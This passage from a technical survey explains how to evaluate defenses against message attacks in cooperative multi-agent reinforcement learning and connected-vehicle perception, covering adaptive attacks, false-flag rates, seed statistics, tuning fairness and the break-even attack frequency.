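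Their full method, R-MACRL, treats defense as a two-player zero-sum game in which the team's expected return is the defender's gain and the attacker's loss. The defender looks for a strategy $\pi_D$ that does as well as possible against the attacker's best reply $\pi_A$:

$$\max_{\pi_D}\min_{\pi_A}\ \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t r_t \,\middle|\, \pi_A,\pi_D\right].$$

A small example with invented team returns illustrates how it works.

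| | Attack X | Attack Y |
|---|---|---|
| Filter A | 36 | 24 |
| Filter B | 28 | 32 |

If the attacker knows which filter the team uses, filter A guarantees only 24 and filter B only 28. A team that picks filter A a quarter of the time and filter B otherwise averages 30 against either attack. This mix is the team's equilibrium strategy for the attacks in the table.

R-MACRL then trains a new attacker against the defender's current mixture of filters and a new filter against the attacker's current mixture of attacks. It adds both to the table, solves the larger game and repeats until training no longer produces a better reply or it reaches a set number of rounds.

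This method raised the expected return by about 2 to 11 percent over a single filter in all eight comparisons. In the harder version of Predator Prey, the return rose from 31.91 to 35.38. Two of the comparisons had two attackers, but the attackers couldn't communicate or cooperate, so these comparisons don't show how well the method handles a coordinated attack.

Expected return is averaged over a mixture of attackers, and a new attacker could do more damage than that average suggests. The most direct check would be to train a new attacker from scratch against the finished mixture of filters. The performance lost when there is no attack also needs to be measured for the mixture of filters. If the defender chooses a filter at the start of each episode, this loss is the average of the filters' individual losses, weighted by how often each is chosen. With the mixture above and losses of 4 for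 filter A and 1 for filter B, it would be 1.75.

### Four vehicle defenses against subtler attacks

Tao and colleagues tested ROBOSAC, *CP-Guard* and two other vehicle defenses, GCP and CAD. GCP checks whether detected objects are consistent across space and time. CAD has vehicles exchange maps of which places are free, occupied or out of view, and looks for conflicts between the maps. The tests used 300 scenes in which the attacker invents an object (spoofing) and 300 in which it hides one (removal), with three to five vehicles in each scene. The table shows the percentage of attacks each defense stopped. MVIG is the researchers' new attack.

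| Attack | ROBOSAC | CP-Guard | GCP | CAD | Honest messages flagged by CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 2.2% |
| Earlier spoofing attack | 12.0 | 18.1 | 12.2 | 83.5 | 0.8% |
| Earlier removal attack | 14.2 | 21.4 | 15.0 | 90.1 | 1.0% |
| Earlier blind-area attack | 23.0 | 37.0 | 28.0 | 90.5 | 1.8% |
| MVIG spoofing | 14.8 | 17.2 | 13.0 | 32.0 | 9.1% |
| MVIG removal | 12.2 | 21.3 | 14.2 | 78.2 | 1.4% |

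GCP has the lowest false-flag rate of the four defenses, at 1.8 percent compared with 1.9 percent for ROBOSAC, but it stops only 12 to 28 percent of attacks other than the basic one. An evaluator who ran only the basic attack would consider all four defenses perfect and might choose GCP for its low false-flag rate.

Against the three defenses that compare detection results, MVIG was no better overall than the earlier targeted attacks. ROBOSAC stopped slightly more of the MVIG spoofing attacks than of the earlier ones. A standard attack with a narrower goal can therefore get past these defenses without being adaptive. Liu and colleagues' SABER experiment, in which ROBOSAC caught fewer than 6 percent of attackers, is consistent with this.

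MVIG had its largest effect on CAD, which stopped 83.5 percent of the earlier spoofing attacks but only 32.0 percent of the new ones. That is an absolute drop of 51.5 percentage points; the paper's headline figure of "up to 62%" is the relative drop. MVIG's design accounts for the kind of check CAD performs, but the paper describes no training against a complete defended system, so an attack optimized specifically against CAD might do even better.

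CAD did better when the MVIG attack lasted longer. It stopped 48.2 percent of spoofing attacks that continued for one more frame and 63.2 percent of those that continued for three more. It also did better with more honest vehicles, stopping 15.1 percent of the single-frame attacks with one honest vehicle, 32.0 percent with two and 36.2 percent with three. The other defenses' results hardly changed with the number of honest vehicles.

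A different threshold would probably not have solved the problem. For the longest attacks, the area under CAD's ROC curve was 0.77 against MVIG and 0.85 to 0.91 against the other attacks, so MVIG's malicious messages were harder to tell from honest ones across the whole range of thresholds.

Average precision (AP) can barely change even when an attack succeeds. Without a defense, the basic attack lowered AP by 62.7 points. The earlier spoofing attack succeeded 92.4 percent of the time but lowered AP by only 1.9 points, because one invented car has little effect on an average over many objects. If we measure protection only as recovered AP, even a perfect defense against the spoofing attack gains less than two points.

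The paper's main results don't include AP with a defense switched on. It is also unclear how CAD could stop every basic attack while flagging only 71.3 percent of malicious messages. Reporting the team's score under each attack would have made it easier to compare the defense's benefit with the performance lost when there is no attack.

### When an attack makes honest vehicles look guilty

CAD flagged 0.8 percent of honest messages under the earlier spoofing attack and 9.1 percent under MVIG spoofing. An attack can therefore make a defense discard more honest information, even if the defense catches some corrupted messages.

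The difference is probably too large to be chance. If each of the 300 scenes contributes two honest messages, the rates correspond to about 5 and 55 false flags. But both rates come from runs with an attacker, and the paper gives no attack-free rate. When the MVIG attack continued for one more frame, the rate was only 1.5 percent, and with three more frames it was 1.2 percent. The increase may occur only in very short attacks, though an attacker can choose how long to attack.

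Tao and colleagues don't explain the increase. CAD relies on agreement among vehicles about places the ego vehicle can't see, so a false object there may make an honest vehicle's map look like the outlier.

In Liu and colleagues' tests with the same type of detector and fusion, excluding one honest vehicle from every frame lowered AP by 10.61 points. As a rough estimate, an increase of 8.3 percentage points in false flags would therefore lower AP by about 0.9 points per honest vehicle. The attack lowered undefended AP by only 1.8 points, so the defense's mistakes could add considerably to the damage.

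GCP's false-flag rate also varied, from 0.6 to 6.4 percent, depending on the attack and how long it lasted. The rates for SABER and LUCIA changed during attacks too, as described earlier.

The ideal run defined earlier doesn't show whether a defended team loses more to corrupted messages it accepts or to honest messages it rejects. One more run can separate them for any defense that makes yes-or-no decisions about messages. The evaluator records which messages the defense accepted under attack, replays the same scenes with those decisions, and removes any corrupted messages from the accepted set. If $A_R$ is the replay score, then

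$$A_I - A_D = (A_I - A_R) + (A_R - A_D).$$

The first part is the loss from rejecting honest messages, and the second is the harm from accepting corrupted ones. Suppose the ideal score is 80, the replay score is 77 and the defended score is 75. The team then loses 3 points from rejecting honest messages and another 2 from accepting corrupted ones. This method works directly for vehicle detection on recorded frames. In a search task, different messages lead the agents to different places, so the evaluator has to run the defense as usual and remove the corrupted messages just before the agents act.

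### Are these attacks realistic?

Developers of defenses can object that a real attacker would know much less than the attacker in an adaptive test. Sun and colleagues point out that an attacker may not know the victim's policy, its reward or how the environment works. Xue and colleagues assumed a black-box attacker for similar reasons, but the attacker still learned to get around the filter. It needed many practice episodes and the team's reward, and a real attacker could probably get both only from a good simulator.

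The objection is weaker for connected vehicles, since compromising one usually gives the attacker a copy of the shared perception model. In *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*, the attacker has such a copy but doesn't know how the victim tracks objects or plans its route, and can't see other vehicles' data from the current frame.

Less accurate information weakens an attack. When Tao and colleagues added errors to 30 percent of the attacker's estimate of what other vehicles could see, CAD stopped 52.1 percent of MVIG spoofing attacks instead of 32.0 percent. That is still far below its 83.5 percent rate against the earlier attack. They argue that a real attacker wouldn't face errors this large, because CAD requires vehicles to share accurate maps.

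A second objection, which is true of some attacks, is that an attack subtle enough to escape detection will do little harm. *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving* notes that false objects in a vehicle's blind spots tend to be far away, and in one typical case the nearest was more than 20 meters from the victim. The MVIG results show a similar trade-off. CAD stopped 40.2 percent of spoofing attacks restricted to a 15-meter zone but only 14.8 percent of those allowed anywhere in a 50-meter zone.

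But small errors near the vehicle can be dangerous. The same paper studied attacks that shift the apparent position of a real vehicle by at most half a meter per frame. Existing defenses detected fewer than 13 percent of them. In simulated driving, one version of the attack caused unnecessary braking in 75 percent of scenarios, and another increased the risk of a collision in 40 percent. The paper's own defense detected 58 to 84 percent of the attacks at a false positive rate of 5 percent, so catching subtle attacks may mean rejecting more messages from honest senders.

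AP may not drop at all when this kind of harm occurs. If a detector places an otherwise perfect box half a meter to the side of a two-meter-wide car's true position, the IoU is still 0.6. The detection counts as correct at a threshold of 0.5, even though the car may now appear to be entering the victim's lane. An evaluator should therefore also measure braking, collisions or distance to other vehicles.

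A certificate is the strongest argument against requiring adaptive tests, because it guarantees a minimum score under every attack within the adversary budget. Adaptive tests can still show how the team actually performs when the certificate's conditions fail or its guaranteed score is low. They can also expose mistakes, because a score below the guaranteed minimum means that the implementation or one of the proof's assumptions is wrong.

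### Running an adaptive test

1. State what the attacker knows and controls. This includes the network, the defense's rules and thresholds, the victim's reward, the messages the attacker can see, the number of corrupted senders and how far each message may change. If it's unclear how much a real attacker would know, test at least two levels, such as one attacker with full access and one that learns only from the team's performance.

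2. Optimize the attack against the whole defended system, including any voting, reliability weights, trust histories and rules for falling back on the agent's own view. For defenses that remember past behavior, the attack should run over complete episodes or drives. The attacker should train until its results level off. As a check, test the defended system against standard attacks too. If the adaptive attack does less damage than one designed without knowledge of the defense, its optimization has probably failed.

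3. Include an attack that aims to get honest messages rejected. Report the false rejection rate with and without this attack, along with the team's score. For AME or ADMAC, which don't reject individual messages outright, the equivalent is to measure how often the attack stops a useful honest report from affecting the decision.

4. Report the score for every attack and highlight the worst one. It may differ from the worst attack on the undefended team, as it did for *CP-Guard*, so the evaluator should identify each separately.

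The lowest of several noisy scores tends to overstate the damage. If ten attacks are equally harmful and each measured score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the lowest score is about 1.5 points too low on average. Running the worst attack again on new scenes or with new random seeds corrects for this.

The team's performance loss without an attack and its worst score under attack must come from the same version of the defense, with the same thresholds and budget. Otherwise a developer could report the performance loss of a lenient setting and the protection of a strict one. If the developer changes the defense after an attack succeeds, both need to be measured again. For example, Tao and colleagues suggest that vehicles could add noise to the data they share or randomly vary what they share, but expect a trade-off between resistance to attacks and perception accuracy.

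## Checking a published result and weighing the cost

Papers on defenses usually report plenty of scores, but many omit one that readers need to work out how much cooperative performance a defense sacrifices. The checks below start with the numbers most important for this.

### An ordered check

1. Recompute the headline figure from the paper's own results, and note whether it is a relative change or a number of points. Ma and colleagues state that under a learned attack, DMAC improved on the other defenses by 47.9 to 81.9 percent when they added it to the communication method T2MAC. In Traffic Junction, their results show a win rate of 70.4 percent for DMAC and 50.8 percent for AME. That is an improvement of 19.6 points, or 38.6 percent, which is below the stated range.

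2. Find the undefended and defended clean scores, and check that the two teams had the same network, training and tuning.

3. Find the no-communication score and calculate the share of the communication gain lost.

4. Check which adversary budget the clean run used, and whether the attacked runs used the same one. Then look for runs in which the real number of attackers differed from the budget.

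5. Check whether the researchers changed the team size while keeping the task the same. One task with nine agents and another with ten don't answer this.

6. Find out whether the attacker optimized its messages against the defended system.

7. Find out what the researchers repeated. Five separately trained teams are much better evidence than five test runs of one team.

The table applies checks 2 to 7 to seven defenses. "Not found" means the paper's text doesn't clearly report the item, though the researchers may have measured it.

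| Defense | Undefended clean score | Defended clean score | No-communication score | Budget varied or misjudged | Team size varied | Adaptive attack | Repeated seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AME | Yes, in plots | Yes, in plots | Yes, in plots | Yes | Not found | Probably | Five |
| ROBOSAC | 81.3 AP | Not found | 63.5 AP | Attacker share varied, but AP only at 20% | Not found | Not found | Ten repeats of some tests, one scene |
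| ADMAC | Yes, in plots | Yes, in plots | Not found | No budget to set, attack rate varied | Not found | Unclear | Five |
| DMAC | Yes | Yes | Not found | Not found | Not found | Unclear | Not found |
| MATE, in SABER's tests | Not found | Flag rates only | Not found | Penalty varied, always one attacker | Three to five agents, pooled | Not found | Fixed inputs, no random element |
| PRBI | 80.73 AP | Not found | 56.35 AP | One to four attackers, but AP only for two | Yes, but only for speed | Not found | Not found |
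| SABER | Not found | Flag rates only | Not found | Always one attacker | Three to five agents, pooled | Not found | Fixed inputs, no random element |

Only AME has all three attack-free scores, and none of the papers clearly reports reward or accuracy for the same task at several team sizes.

Some of the gaps would take little work to fill. Li and colleagues ran ROBOSAC without attackers when they tested how well it estimates the attacker share, but they reported the number of samplings and not the AP. Scoring the boxes from such a run over all 100 frames would give the missing clean AP.

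Ma and colleagues describe an attacker that learns to minimize the victim's reward, then write that the DMAC team won 60.4 percent of its StarCraft games against "the same attack". The DMAC entry for adaptive attacks is "unclear" because this phrase could mean that they trained the attacker only once, against the undefended team. In that case, DMAC never faced an attacker that had adapted to it.

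A missing entry limits the conclusions a paper can support, but it isn't evidence against the defense, and another paper may report the missing value. For MATE, the trust-poisoning study described earlier reports an attack-free AP.

### How certain is the difference?

Two teams trained by the same method end up with different policies, because training starts from random network weights and involves random exploration. A seed is the number that fixes this randomness. A finished team also scores differently from one episode to the next. If researchers train $n$ teams and test each in $m$ episodes, the variance of the average score is about

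$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{nm},$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation between trained teams and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ is the standard deviation between episodes of one team. Running more episodes shrinks only the second term.

Suppose the win rates of trained teams have a standard deviation of 3 points. At a win rate of 80 percent, the result of a single game has a standard deviation of 40 points. Five teams with 500 episodes each then give an average with a standard error of 1.6 points. Running ten times as many episodes per team would lower the standard error only to 1.4, while training four times as many teams would lower it to 0.8. A researcher who treated the original 2,500 episodes as independent would report a standard error of 0.8, half the true value.

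Readers need to know what variation an error bar measures. Yu and colleagues plot standard errors for their five models per setting, but don't say whether these describe variation between models or between episodes.

When the detectors stay the same throughout, testing more scenes matters more than running more seeds. Li and colleagues averaged some ROBOSAC results over ten repetitions, but all of them came from the same 20 seconds of driving at one intersection. The repetitions show how much the score depends on which teammates the vehicle randomly draws, but not how it would change at another intersection.

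If many scenes are available, an evaluator can estimate this uncertainty by repeatedly sampling whole scenes at random, with replacement, and computing AP with and without the defense on each sample. After a few thousand samples, the middle 95 percent of the differences gives an approximate 95 percent confidence interval for the AP lost to the defense when there is no attack. Sampling single frames instead would make the interval too narrow, because neighboring frames show nearly the same objects.

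Using the same scenes for both systems is an example of pairing. The variance of the difference between an undefended score $U$ and a defended score $D$ is

$$\mathrm{Var}(U-D) = \mathrm{Var}(U) + \mathrm{Var}(D) - 2\,\mathrm{Cov}(U,D).$$

If the defended and undefended teams both score higher in easy scenes and lower in hard ones, the covariance of their scores is positive and the difference is more precise than either score. Pairing works well for a filter added to a trained policy. For defenses that retrain the team, sharing a seed may help little because the two training runs soon diverge, but both teams can still start their test episodes from the same positions.

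In this invented example, each row shows the win rates of an undefended team and of the same trained team with a filter switched on.

| Seed | Undefended | Defended | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82 | 79 | 3 |
| 2 | 78 | 79 | −1 |
| 3 | 85 | 81 | 4 |
| 4 | 80 | 77 | 3 |
| 5 | 75 | 74 | 1 |
| Average | 80 | 78 | 2 |

The losses have a standard deviation of 2, so their average has a standard error of $2/\sqrt{5} = 0.89$. With five pairs, a 95 percent confidence interval extends 2.78 standard errors to each side of the average, so the interval for the clean cost runs from −0.5 to 4.5 points. Without pairing, it would run from −2.9 to 6.9.

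Because the interval includes zero, a paper could truthfully report "no significant drop". But if the team scores 70 without communication, communication adds 10 points, and the data are compatible with losing 45 percent of that gain. Even if the true loss were 2 points, an experiment of this size would show a significant drop only about 40 percent of the time. Ten seeds would raise that to 80 percent.

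To support a claim that the performance loss is negligible, the researchers should state in advance the largest loss they would call negligible, then show that the whole interval lies below that limit. If the limit were 1 point in this example, they would need about 18 seeds to get an interval that extends 1 point to each side of the estimate. They might need more, because the estimated loss may not be exactly zero.

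Checking whether error bars overlap is not a reliable way to tell whether performance was lost. In the example, the two teams' separate 95 percent intervals overlap almost completely, but four of the five pairs show a loss.

### How much tuning can change

Differences in tuning can be larger than the effect a researcher is trying to measure. The most extensive evidence comes from *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025), which reports 82,620 experiments. The researchers tested three common learning algorithms on 18 tasks involving robot hands, drones, traffic lights and power grids. Starting from default settings, they changed one of 15 hyperparameters at a time. Hyperparameters are choices made before training, such as the learning rate or network size.

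The total is the product of 5 seeds, 18 tasks, 34 variants and 27 test conditions. If each combination of seed, task and variant was one training run, 3,060 teams were trained and each was tested 27 times. One condition had no disturbance. In 13 others, a disturbance continued while the team acted, which measured robustness. In the last 13, the team started from the state a disturbance had left behind, which measured its ability to recover.

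Six of the disturbances altered what agents observed, six altered their actions and one changed the environment, for example an object's mass. The attacks on observations and actions ranged from random noise to learned attacks, and affected either all agents slightly or one agent more strongly.

Robustness to one kind of disturbance poorly predicted robustness to another. A team that coped with altered actions could still fail when its observations were altered, and a team that coped with small disturbances to every agent could fail when a single agent was heavily disturbed. The paper calls these kinds of robustness "uncorrelated", which is a little too strong, since its tests show only that correlations were significantly lower across kinds than within them.

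None of the 13 disturbances altered messages, so the study doesn't measure how well communication defenses generalize. It does give a reason to test a defense separately against false messages, lost messages and faulty sensors, because success against one may not reliably predict success against the others.

On average, choosing the best hyperparameters for each task, with no other changes, raised performance without a disturbance by 52.6 percent, robustness by 34.8 percent and recovery by 60.3 percent. The researchers then applied these settings to ERNIE, a method designed to make teams robust. They raised ERNIE's performance without a disturbance by 89.4 percent and its robustness by 65.8 percent over its default settings.

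Those averages probably overstate what tuning would achieve on new runs. The researchers picked the best settings for each task after seeing the results, and the main text doesn't describe testing those settings on fresh runs. Their advice on early stopping, which means keeping the best version of a team from any point in training, has the same problem. They chose that version partly by its robustness, so it could hardly score worse than the final one.

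The significance tests may also overstate the strength of the evidence. Several use 162 pairs, which is the number of tasks times three algorithms times three measures. If the pairs arose that way, each trained team contributed three related results that the test treated as independent.

Even if the true gains were only a fifth as large, they would matter for the defenses in this field. DMAC raised the attack-free win rate by 2.1 to 5.7 points in the comparisons by Ma and colleagues, and a better learning rate could plausibly do the same for an undefended team. Tuning may also make a team seem robust in a test with weak attacks, even if its defense does nothing. In the large study, teams that scored better in normal conditions tended to hold up better under mild disturbances, although the link weakened as the disturbances became more severe.

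Researchers should tune the undefended and defended teams with the same number of settings, the same seeds and the same rule for choosing the final settings. If they choose the undefended team's settings by its clean score and the defended team's by its score under attack, part of the defended team's lower clean score will come from that choice.

Trying more settings for one team than for the other can create a difference in their reported scores even when no setting is better than another. If scores vary randomly between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of 20 runs will be about 3.7 points above the average. A researcher who reports that run for the defended team, and a single run with default settings for the undefended team, could hide a real loss of 3 points.

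Sun and colleagues give a good example of a fair comparison. They found that shuffling the order of incoming messages halved the number of training steps FoodCollector agents needed. AME already shuffles messages because it draws random subsets, so they also shuffled them for the undefended and adversarially trained teams. Otherwise, AME would have had an advantage unrelated to voting.

### How often must attacks happen for a defense to pay?

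A defended team does worse when nobody attacks and, if the defense works, better when somebody does. Let $p$ be the share of episodes or frames with an attack. With the scores defined earlier, the undefended and defended teams average

$$(1-p)S_U + pA_U \qquad\text{and}\qquad (1-p)S_D + pA_D.$$

The defended team has the higher average when

$$p(A_D - A_U) > (1-p)(S_U - S_D).$$

Solving for $p$ gives the break-even frequency:

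$$p^* = \frac{S_U - S_D}{(S_U - S_D) + (A_D - A_U)} = \frac{\text{clean cost}}{\text{clean cost} + \text{performance saved under attack}}.$$

If the clean cost is zero or negative and the defense helps under attack, it pays at any attack frequency.

For ROBOSAC, the undefended scores were 81.3 without an attack and 39.7 under one, and the defended score under attack was 77.3. The defended clean score is unknown, but suppose it is also 77.3. The clean cost is then 4.0 points and the defense saves 37.6 points under attack, so

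$$p^* = \frac{4.0}{4.0 + 37.6} \approx 10\%.$$

If attackers are present in fewer than a tenth of frames, the vehicle gets a higher average AP by trusting all its teammates. With a defended clean score of 78.0, the rough upper estimate given earlier, that threshold would fall to 8 percent. If the vehicle first checked whether all five teammates agreed, and this cut the loss in clean score to half a point, the threshold would be 1.3 percent. A small improvement in the clean score can therefore make a defense worthwhile when attacks are much rarer.

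Ignoring all messages gives 63.5 AP no matter how often attacks occur. It would beat the undefended team if attacks affected more than 43 percent of frames, but it wouldn't beat ROBOSAC at any attack frequency under these assumptions.

Ma and colleagues measured all four scores for R-MACRL, the defense that repairs messages, so its break-even frequency can be calculated without assuming any of them. The table uses their results for T2MAC and the learned attack.

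| Task | Clean cost | Points saved under attack | Break-even frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| StarCraft | 0.3 | 5.4 | 5% |
| Cooperative Navigation | 2.5 | 9.7 | 20% |
| Traffic Junction | 0.9 | 1.6 | 36% |
| Predator Prey | 0.6 | 0.3 | 67% |

The defense reduced clean performance most in Cooperative Navigation, but it was hardest to justify in Predator Prey, where it saved almost no performance. Losing less than 1 point of clean performance therefore isn't enough to make a defense worthwhile. The last three rows, especially the last, could change a lot with new seeds, because errors of a few tenths of a point are large compared with the numbers in the formula.

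Uncertainty in the clean cost makes the break-even frequency uncertain too. In the invented five-seed example, if the defense saves 30 points under attack, the best estimate of the break-even frequency is 6 percent, but the upper end of the interval for the clean cost gives 13 percent.

The threshold also depends on the attack used, so $A_U$ should come from the worst attack on the undefended team and $A_D$ from the worst attack on the defended team.

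### When averages mislead

Every point of AP counts equally in an average, but a single missed object can cause a crash. Liu and colleagues simulated a car turning left across oncoming traffic while its view of an approaching vehicle was blocked. When an attack continuously removed that vehicle from the list of obstacles, the two collided. Hiding one vehicle for a few seconds would barely change the average AP over a long drive.

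The break-even formula gives a strange result for attacks of this kind. Tao and colleagues tested a targeted spoofing attack that lowered AP by only 1.9 points. By the formula, a defense that stopped this attack completely but lost 4 points without an attack would be worth using only if more than 68 percent of frames were attacked. Few people would accept cars that can be made to see false obstacles just because the attack affects fewer frames than that.

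The remedy is to put the outcome that matters into the formula. Here is another invented example. Suppose a defense raises the crash rate on trips without an attack from 1.0 to 1.2 per million, because it sometimes discards an honest warning. On trips with an attack, it lowers the crash rate from 5 percent to 1 percent. Then

$$p^* = \frac{0.0000002}{0.0000002 + 0.04} \approx 0.0005\%,$$

so the defense pays if an attacker targets more than one trip in 200,000. The same calculation can also count against a defense. If the discarded warnings raised the crash rate without an attack to 100 per million, the threshold would be about one trip in 400.

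Crashes are too rare to count directly in most tests, but evaluators can use missed objects in the vehicle's path and time to collision instead.

Averages can also mislead because attackers choose when to attack rather than striking at random. Suppose an attacker is active in only 1 percent of frames, all of them among the 5 percent in which the ego vehicle's view is dangerously blocked. The attack frequency in those blocked frames is 20 percent. On the ROBOSAC estimate, the defense would seem to be a waste over the whole drive but worthwhile in the blocked frames. The clean cost is probably higher in those frames too, because honest messages help most when the view is blocked. The evaluator should therefore measure all four scores separately for dangerous situations, instead of applying an average clean cost to them.

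An attacker can also time an attack to evade the defense. SABER needs repeated evidence about the same object, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that an attack of one or two frames may end before the defense responds. An attacker who switches between objects also leaves too little evidence about each one. When vehicles shared lists of objects, SABER detected invented objects much more often in ten-frame attacks than in seven-frame attacks, so an attacker who knew this would keep attacks short.

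Such short attacks may do less harm. Liu and colleagues cite a tracker that runs at 30 frames per second and forgets an established object only after 60 missed detections in a row, or two seconds. To erase a car from that tracker, an attacker has to continue long enough for SABER to gather evidence. But fake objects could cause sudden braking sooner, so an evaluator should test short attacks on the complete driving system.

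A defense may also change the attack frequency. If attackers give up because the defense works, the team will see few attacks, and someone applying the formula to recent records might switch the defense off. The relevant frequency is how often attackers would strike an undefended team, which is hard to know in advance. A report is more informative if it gives $p^*$ and lets each operator judge whether their risk is above it than if it assumes one attack frequency for everyone.

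### A results table for authors

The table below is for recording the numbers needed for the checks in this section. The first three columns use the same team and the same real number of attackers, and differ only in the budget that the defense assumes. The last column uses a larger team on the same task. Each score needs a 95 percent confidence interval, and a note should name the attack used for each score measured under attack. "Critical failures" are the single errors that matter most in the task, such as a missed pedestrian.

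| Result | Correct budget | Budget too low | Budget too high | Larger team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team size / real attackers / assumed attackers | … / … / … | … / … / … | … / … / … | … / … / … |
| No-communication score | … (… to …) | Same | Same | … (… to …) |
| Undefended clean score | … (… to …) | Same | Same | … (… to …) |
| Defended clean score | … (… to …) | … (… to …) | … (… to …) | … (… to …) |
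| Clean cost, from paired runs | … (… to …) | … (… to …) | … (… to …) | … (… to …) |
| Share of communication gain lost | …% | …% | …% | …% |
| False rejection rate without an attack | …% | …% | …% | …% |
| Undefended score, worst attack | … (… to …) | Same | Same | … (… to …) |
| Defended score, worst adaptive attack | … (… to …) | … (… to …) | … (… to …) | … (… to …) |
| Ideal-defense score under attack | … (… to …) | Same | Same | … (… to …) |
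| Break-even attack frequency | …% | …% | …% | …% |
| Critical failures without an attack, undefended / defended | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
| Critical failures under attack, undefended / defended | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
| Training seeds / test episodes or scenes per seed | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
| Hyperparameter settings tried, undefended / defended | … / … | … / … | … / … | … / … |
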